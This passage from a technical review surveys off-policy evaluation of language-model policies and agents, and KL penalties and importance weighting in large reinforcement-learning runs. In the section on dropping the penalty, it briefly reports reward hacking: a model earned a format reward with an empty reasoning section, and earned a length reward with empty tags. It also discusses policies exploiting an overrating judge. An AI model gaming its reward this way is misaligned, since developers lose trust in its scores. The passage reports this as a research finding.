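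With raw weights, the effective sample size was only 0.4% to 0.7% of the 4,961 responses, or about 20 to 35, for every policy except the clone. To stabilise the weights, the researchers replaced them with a combination of rising and falling functions of the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size for the modified prompt from 0.6% to 95%, but the rankings stayed close to random.

A high effective sample size can prevent a correct estimate because it keeps the estimate close to the reference's average. The unhelpful policy's effective sample size was 85%, which gives weights with a standard deviation of 0.43. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the estimate can't differ from the reference's average by more than 0.21. The policy's true score was below that average by roughly 0.27 or more. The small error of 0.025 has a similar explanation.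 The remaining policies performed about as well as the reference, so an estimator that reports something near the reference's average for all of them gets their scores nearly right but can't rank them.

The direct method ranks well mostly because it uses new samples, since even raw judge scores got 91% of pairs right. Calibration mainly corrected the levels of the estimates. Without it, none of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The doubly robust estimators add weighted logs to the new samples, which did not improve the results.

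### Agents

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* covers tasks with many turns. Its four benchmarks are HotpotQA (answering questions by looking up documents), ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text-based world), ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The researchers used other models' logs to estimate the performance of publicly released, fine-tuned agents, then ran the agents to obtain their true scores. To vary each agent's quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones.

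When half the actions were random, the log weights of whole runs reached magnitudes of 18 to 35 nats, depending on the benchmark. A log weight of 35 nats corresponds to a weight of about 10¹⁵. Importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates fluctuated by factors of 10²⁰ or more. One doubly robust estimate on HotpotQA, which scores answers from 0 to 1, had a magnitude of 6 × 10²⁰.

The researchers also measured rank correlation, which is 1 when an estimator puts the policies in the right order and −1 when it reverses them. Over six configurations, it averaged −0.61 for importance sampling and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator. It averaged +0.48 for self-normalised weights, but the researchers attribute that method's apparent successes to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent.

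Importance sampling probably ranked the policies backwards because of the random actions. A random choice always has some chance of matching the logged action, even if the trained agent would almost never take that action. More randomness therefore raises many of the weights, which raises the estimate while true performance falls.

### Why the weights fail on text

Response length is the most general cause, because the weights of successive tokens multiply. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), this can let a few responses dominate an update in reinforcement learning.

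The likelihoods are also unreliable. Computing a weight requires each model's probability for a response it may not have written. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this for their chat models, and that only one of the companies hosting open models did so reliably. Even with that company's service, the clone's effective sample size was 26%, although identical policies should have weights of 1 and an effective sample size of 100%. The researchers suspect differences in how the service splits text into tokens, along with rounding and other variation between runs. If the noise in a response's log weight is Gaussian, a standard deviation of 1.2 nats produces an effective sample size of 26%. Independent errors with a standard deviation of only 0.07 nats per token would produce that much noise in a 300-token response.

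For agents, the probability of a text can differ from the probability of an action. In one ALFWorld run, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." while already standing there. The software replaced this invalid command with the first of the closest valid matches, "go to cabinet 1". The probability of going to the cabinet is therefore the sum of the probabilities of every text that the software would convert into that command, which nobody can compute. The logged agents also always chose their most likely text, so that text had probability 1 and every other text had probability 0. The study's weights instead use the probabilities each text would have had if the models had sampled.

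Little overlap between the models is a further cause. *Causal Judge Evaluation* measures it by defining a "typical" region that contains 90% of the new policy's own responses, judged by their average log-probability per token. About 49% of the logged responses fell in this region for the modified prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the larger model. The paper blames this low coverage for the failure of the stabilised weights, and proves that the standard error of a weighted estimate is at least proportional to

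(0.9/√β)·√(1 + χ²),

where β is the share of logged responses in the region and χ² compares the two policies within it. For the larger model, the coverage term is only 2.1, while the reported total is 24. If that total is the product of the two terms, χ² within the region is about 130 and accounts for most of the loss. For the modified prompt, the coverage term is 1.3 and the total is 61.

The researchers concede that they can't cleanly separate the effects of bad likelihoods from those of poor overlap. The agent study's researchers ran the models themselves and still found enormous weights, which suggests that better access would not be enough.

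Importance sampling can work on whole responses when the developer chooses which policy supplies the data. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often safety-trained models give harmful answers. They sampled from altered versions of each model that gave such answers more often but were kept close to the original. Their weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A developer working from an old log can't choose the reference policy.

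### What the calibrated judge assumes

A judge calibrated on the reference policy's outputs can evaluate a new policy without a limit on divergence, provided the judge's errors still average zero on the new policy's outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends testing this assumption for each policy by labelling about 50 to 200 of its responses. The clone, the modified prompt and the larger model passed. The unhelpful policy failed because the calibrated judge overrated its responses by 0.31 on average. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

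Divergence would not have predicted which policies failed. The larger model and the unhelpful policy had similar raw effective sample sizes, 0.7% and 0.4%, yet the judge was accurate on average for one and badly wrong about the other. The error-transfer bound can't distinguish them either. An effective sample size of 0.7% makes the factor √(1 + χ²) about 12, so the bound is vacuous for both unless the judge's root-mean-square error is below about 0.08.

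The check has limited precision. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02, and a bias of that size would usually pass the check. The check also tests only the average error, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Because GPT-5 supplied the "true" grades, the experiment does not show how well the calibration would carry over if humans did the grading.

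### Distances between embeddings

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use labelled reference outputs without computing any likelihoods. They convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Their method, OTROPE, then works in three steps:

1. It averages a judge's scores over unlabelled responses from the new policy.
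2. It chooses weights for the labelled reference responses so that their embeddings match the new policy's as closely as possible. Closeness is the smallest total distance one would have to move the weight to turn one distribution into the other.
3. It adds the weighted average of the judge's errors on the labelled responses.

The test used human preference data, where a policy's true performance was its win rate against a pool of other models. The judge was a weighted average of small language models. The table gives mean absolute errors over ten repetitions.

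| Estimator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Equal weights | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

OTROPE's advantage is clear for the two GPT models, but for Claude its error varied so much between repetitions that its lead over the doubly robust estimator could be due to chance. The comparison with importance sampling is also indirect, because Xiang and colleagues had no token probabilities and had to estimate the importance weights with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' outputs apart.

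OTROPE replaces the divergence bound with the assumptions that the reference's outputs cover the new policy's in the embedding space and that the judge makes similar errors on nearby texts. The first assumption is much weaker than requiring the exact texts to overlap. The second is doubtful for tasks where a small change in wording matters. In a related example from the agent study, two descriptions of a situation can differ only by a negation and be close in meaning-based embeddings, yet lead to entirely different outcomes.

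The choice of embedding also mattered. When Xiang and colleagues used a weighted average of the small judges, replacing their neural embedding with one based on word counts cut the error for GPT-4 from 0.049 to 0.013. When they used a majority vote instead, the same change raised the error from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimator's 0.105. The proven error bound can also shrink slowly as labels are added, because one of its terms shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of labels and d₀ is roughly the number of dimensions along which the embeddings vary. If d₀ is 10, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many labels.

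Neither chat study included a policy trained against the judge that scored it. Such training would favour responses that the judge overrates. The audit of the judge could still detect the resulting bias because it uses labels from the new policy, but OTROPE has no such labels.

### Simulating the environment

The agent study proposes a world model, a network trained on logged runs to predict how the environment responds to each action. The new agent acts inside this simulation, and another network predicts its rewards. This method needs no importance weights, but the simulation has to stay accurate for an agent that didn't produce the logs, and errors in the simulation can accumulate over a run.

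The world model's rank correlation averaged +0.82, the best of any method, but its estimates were far from the true scores.

| Benchmark | True score, no random actions | Estimate | True score, all actions random | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
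| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

A developer using the ALFWorld estimates would expect a score of 0.78 from an agent that never succeeded in the real test. These estimates can't support a decision that depends on a minimum level of performance.

The evidence on ranking is weaker than the average suggests. Five of the six correlations each compare five policies that differ only in how many of their actions are random. Before the researchers corrected it, a standard estimator called fitted Q evaluation scored about +0.9 in every configuration simply because its formula made the estimate fall as randomness rose. Ranking differently trained agents is a harder and more useful test. The sixth configuration, which mixes two HotpotQA agents at five levels of randomness, is only partly such a test, and its correlation was +0.81.

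### When developers can't just sample the new model

For plain text generation, developers can avoid most of these difficulties by sampling from the new model, though labels are then the scarce resource. With rewards between 0 and 1, labelling 400 new responses gives a standard error of at most 0.025, however far the policy has moved from the reference. A log with an effective sample size of 0.7% would need about 57,000 labelled responses to match those 400. A calibrated judge reduces the cost further. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, GPT-5 grades for all five policies cost $55, while judge scores plus about 250 of those grades cost $4.05 and ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly with all the prompts.

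This approach fails when the outcome depends on something other than the text. Running an agent can be expensive and have irreversible effects, and a coaching program's effect on its users can't be measured without users. Developers can simulate the users, but *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) finds that simulators trained on logged conversations become distorted when the policy they talk to changes. Describing the new policy to the simulator reduces the distortion, as does controlling the simulator's behaviour at each step based on the conversation so far.

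Researchers who must rely on logs often evaluate a small set of choices instead of the text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates only the coach's choice of tool and answer style. At most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the clipping threshold of 50. The researchers treat each turn separately and do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value.

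In medicine, estimates of a policy's performance remain uncertain even when it has few treatments to choose from. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, restrict a language model to 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses so they can compute the exact probability of each. The model imitates clinicians, and a separate network picks the best of several treatments sampled from it. This best-of-n sampling limits how far the policy can move from the imitator, but they note that it does not guarantee that the records cover every treatment the policy selects. Their doubly robust estimate puts the policy 0.214 above the clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. A second off-policy method gave a consistent result, but nobody has treated patients with the policy, so its true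 performance is unknown.

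## What large training runs show

During reinforcement learning, a language model moves away from two earlier policies, and developers control the two distances for different reasons. Distance from the original reference affects whether a reward model or an old evaluation still applies. Distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, often only a few updates ago, affects how reliable the batch's gradients are. A run can stay close to each batch's policy and still end up very far from the original reference.

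### KL coefficients, resets and runs without a penalty

A KL penalty towards a reference was still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF in 2026, according to Lambert. For reasoning models, which developers train on questions with checkable answers, the penalty's coefficient has become very small. The 2024 paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) used 0.04, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA used 0.0001 in a long training run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). Tang, Cao and colleagues used the same value in *Ring-Zero* (2026) for the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model.

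| Run | β | Reference policy | Limit on the exact optimum's KL, rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32 billion parameters | 0.001 | Replaced by the latest policy every 400 steps | 1,000 nats |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Replaced when validation scores fall or stop improving | 10,000 nats |
| Ring-Zero, first stage | 0.0001 | Replaced by the latest policy every 400 steps | 10,000 nats |
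| Ring-Zero, later stages | 0 | None | None |

These coefficients are far too small for the theorems to guarantee anything about average performance. Pinsker's bound stops limiting the change in performance once the divergence reaches 2 nats, and the exact optimum is guaranteed to stay within 2 nats only if β is at least 0.25. GRPO's original 0.04 is about 6 times smaller than this minimum, and 0.0001 is 2,500 times smaller.

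A small KL coefficient lets the policy move far from the reference but doesn't force it to. For example, if answers are rewarded only as right or wrong and the reference is right 1% of the time, the optimal policy is at most 4.6 nats away. Real training can move the policy further because it also changes style, length and much else that the reward ignores.

Developers publish KL coefficients more readily than the resulting KL divergences. NVIDIA plots KL throughout its run, but measures it from the current reference policy, so the measurement starts over each time the reference is reset. A 2-nat limit would be strict for long responses. Ring-Zero's final model averages about 20,800 tokens per response in its longest reasoning mode. To stay within 2 nats, it could differ from its reference by only about 0.0001 nats per token, which corresponds to changing each token's probability by about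 1.4%.

The penalty in these runs also differs from the one in the theorems. NVIDIA and Tang and colleagues both estimate KL with a formula called K3,

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

computed for each sampled token. Its average over fresh samples from π is KL(π‖π_ref), as intended. But differentiating the formula while holding the samples fixed gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite direction. An optimum under that penalty has no cap on its weights. In the earlier example where the proxy rewards only a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, the optimum at β = 0.1 produced it 0.002% of the time. If that response is a single token, the optimum under the opposite penalty produces it 90% of the time.

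*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes noisy gradients and unstable training to the K3 estimator when sampled tokens have become much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. Its correction multiplies the estimate by the token's importance weight relative to the policy that generated the batch, which restores the intended gradient. The formula divides both the penalty and the reward term by the response's length, so this averaging does not by itself weaken the penalty relative to the reward.

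### When developers drop the penalty

Developers disagree about which runs need a divergence penalty. NVIDIA argues that dropping it suits base models, which have had no fine-tuning, but that models that already reason well benefit from keeping it. Tang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the penalty while training a base model. They then fine-tuned the same base model on the shortest correct responses from that first stage and continued training without the penalty because they thought it would restrict exploration.

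The few comparison runs mostly concern stability. When Tang and colleagues removed the penalty from first-stage training of a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, the reward eventually crashed. The model's outputs also became less varied, and the token probabilities computed by the training and text-generation software increasingly diverged. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports collapse without a penalty and finds that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. By contrast, *Stable Asynchrony* omits the penalty because it limited learning in the paper's own tests.

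With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001, a policy 10 nats from its reference loses only 0.001 of reward. A penalty this small can't outweigh a substantial gain in proxy reward, so it probably works by reducing drift that doesn't increase the proxy reward. In NVIDIA's tests, outputs became much less varied without a penalty, but looser clipping or an adaptive bonus for variety also reduced this loss of variety.

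The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper reports that the best strength for the divergence penalty depends on the task, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. This fits the theory, since the mathematics rewards came from fixed rules, while the general tasks used a generative reward model, which is easier to exploit. The paper doesn't give this as the reason or report the scores behind the finding.

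Checkable answers reduce the need to trust a reward model but don't remove it. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model learned to earn the format reward with an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it with extra empty tags. Tang and colleagues also replaced rule-based checks with another language model's judgement as the problems became harder. The judge is given the correct answer, which limits its mistakes, but it is still a learned proxy. The later stages of training also have no KL penalty.

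### Resetting the reference in practice

A fixed reference can hold back a long run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that standard training on checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL dominates the objective. NVIDIA gives the same reason for resetting its reference policy. With β at 0.0001, though, the KL must reach 1,000 nats before the penalty equals 0.1 of reward, so the penalty seems unlikely to dominate unless a few extreme K3 values inflate the KL estimate or the reward signal has almost disappeared.

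NVIDIA's first run ended with falling validation scores, and extending it caused a sharp drop on programming problems. Training improved again after a reset of the reference policy. But each hard reset also cleared the optimizer's record of earlier gradients. At various points between runs, the developers also added data, penalised responses that failed to stop, doubled the number of samples per question and lengthened the context. The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the starting model on mathematics and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles, but these other changes make it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the reference.

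A cleaner comparison comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which scored policies with a gold reward model. One set of runs reset the reference after each stage, while another kept the original reference and divided β by the stage number. Both would reach the same policy if every stage found its exact optimum. The falling β clearly beat a fixed one, but resets produced more gold reward at a given KL. The researchers suggest that a reset keeps the policy near responses that the reward model already scored well in the previous stage. This agrees with the theory of resets, in which the path taken during training matters even when the exact optimum is the same.

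Most published recipes have no such comparison. Training a trillion-parameter model twice is expensive, so Tang and colleagues ran the comparisons on their smaller model. Their full-size model improved from 84.2% to 92.5% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) during the second stage. This shows that training without a penalty can work after distillation, but not that it works better than training with one. Scores on checkable questions measure true performance on those questions, but they are weak evidence about whether the model has become less honest or less careful elsewhere, where a developer would be relying on the reference.

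### Weights over long responses

Even a run with no reference policy needs importance weights, because the policy that generated a batch differs from the one that learns from it. Developers often generate a large batch and split it across several updates. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 16 updates per batch, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes between 7 and 19. Running generation and training in parallel means that batches come from even older versions of the policy. The two policies can differ even with identical parameters, because generation and training software round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the two programs may also select different parameters for the same token.

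The correct weight is the weight of the whole response, but it is so noisy for long responses that developers use alternatives. In the table, w is the weight of the whole response and w_t is the weight of one token, both relative to the policy that generated the batch.

| Method | Weight in the gradient | Bias it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | w_t, or zero once a token has moved too far in the rewarded direction | Ignores changes in the other tokens and drops some tokens |
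| CISPO, as used for Ring-Zero | w_t, capped at 5 | Ignores changes in the other tokens and understates the largest weights |
| GSPO | w^(1/T) for a response of T tokens, with clipping | Makes the weight depend on the average change per token, not the total |
| Truncated sequence weights | w, capped at a value such as 8 | Understates responses that have become much likelier |
| VESPO | w^a·e^(b(1−w)) | Nearly ignores responses whose weights are far from 1 |

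Length normalisation removes the growth with response length that makes sequence weights unmanageable. In the earlier example with 0.005 nats per token, GSPO gives a typical response a weight of 1.005 at any length, while the correct weight reaches 490 million at 4,000 tokens. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows in a related setting that clipping also changes the policy that training fits if any weight reaches the cap.

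Tang and colleagues compared GRPO, its variant DAPO, CISPO and GSPO, again on the 104-billion-parameter model. CISPO raised the reward fastest and was the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. GSPO kept outputs varied but gave the model little incentive to write longer reasoning. They chose CISPO for its speed and used the KL penalty and other measures to keep training stable.

*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard cap with a smooth function that limits how much any response can contribute. With the settings for responses that score better than average, a response that has become twice as likely gets a weight of 0.2, and one that has become five times as likely gets 0.00015. The method therefore learns almost entirely from responses whose probability has barely changed. This explains its stability, but the method discards much of the batch when the policies are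 far apart.

In tests with eight updates per batch, VESPO averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. VESPO tied with another method on a model with 8 billion parameters and led by 1.5 points on one with 3 billion. Shen and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its average accuracy, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. GRPO scored 57.0% with eight updates per batch but 54.0% with four, although four should be easier, so differences of a few points may be noise. The 10.9-point lead on the largest model is less likely to be.

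*Stable Asynchrony* controls the size of each update instead. It found that when training used batches generated ten updates earlier, the effective sample size collapsed before training did. The KL between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained then rose sharply, and accuracy dropped abruptly. Truncating sequence weights at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other forms of clipping and masking tested, but did not prevent it. The paper's method, VCPO, takes the effective sample size as a share of the batch, divides it by the same share with fresh data, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. It also subtracts from the reward a baseline chosen to minimise the gradient's variance.

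VCPO kept training stable on batches up to 128 updates old, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On a long task with tools, VCPO with batches only two updates old matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 42 hours instead of 105. The method lowers the learning rate when a batch's effective sample size is low, which happens when the batch contains a very large weight. It therefore takes its smallest steps on the responses that the correct formula would emphasise most. This does not change the direction of a single update, but it introduces a bias across many updates.

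Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, randomly accept each token with a probability proportional to its weight. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their original weight. On average, this gives too little weight to tokens that the current policy has made more likely. Li and colleagues prove that the accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution and conclude that the change adds no bias, but removing those tokens changes the distribution of the rejected ones, so their original weights are no longer correct. The bias may be worth accepting in return for less noise.

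Developers can also reduce the mismatch itself. DeepSeek's developers record which experts, or groups of parameters, the generating software selected for each token and use the same ones in training. They found this crucial for stability. When generation excludes unlikely tokens, they exclude the same tokens in training so that both policies choose from the same set. They also skip below-average responses that the current policy has become much less likely to write. This loses some information about mistakes, but they report that it stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

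For Ring-Zero, computing the weight accurately was the most effective correction. The usual method took both probabilities from the generating software, and training collapsed within about 800 steps. Discarding extreme weights postponed the collapse to about step 2,700. Taking the current policy's probability from the training software, which runs the policy that the update changes, prevented collapse for the whole test. The comparison suggests that some of the apparent problem of distance between policies is an error in measuring that distance.

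All these methods allow longer training, which lets the policy move further from the original model. *Limite 1B* combines masking with capped weights and uses learning rates 10 to 20 times the usual value. Even if such a run is stable, a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs may no longer be accurate.

### KL and forgetting

Distance from the starting model seems to predict how much ability a model loses on unrelated tasks, a harm that the training reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on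 opening and closing drawers.

At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less. In the language models, a quadratic curve in KL(π_ref‖π), measured only on prompts from the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The better-known figure of 96%, which Lambert quotes, comes from a small image classifier. In that experiment, KL(π‖π_ref) explained 93% and total variation 80%, while no measure of change in the network's parameters explained more than 58%. The researchers did not test χ².

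The classifier also provides evidence beyond correlation. It labeled images of digits as odd or even, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would minimize the KL from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the solution it reaches rather than from the algorithm itself.

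They attribute the small distance to learning from the model's own outputs. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that used another model's right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, policy gradients converge to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref) among those that are always right. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which is not true of neural networks in general.

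*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting in language models, though it also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. The correlation was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation, and some models with a larger KL had forgotten less. The paper estimated KL from 100 examples, which adds noise, and concludes that the relationship is still not fully understood.

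Neither study gives a KL divergence below which forgetting is safe to ignore. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a shift on one task should damage others, and they did not test the largest models. They also did not study reinforcement learning on batches from an older policy, which most of the large runs described here use.
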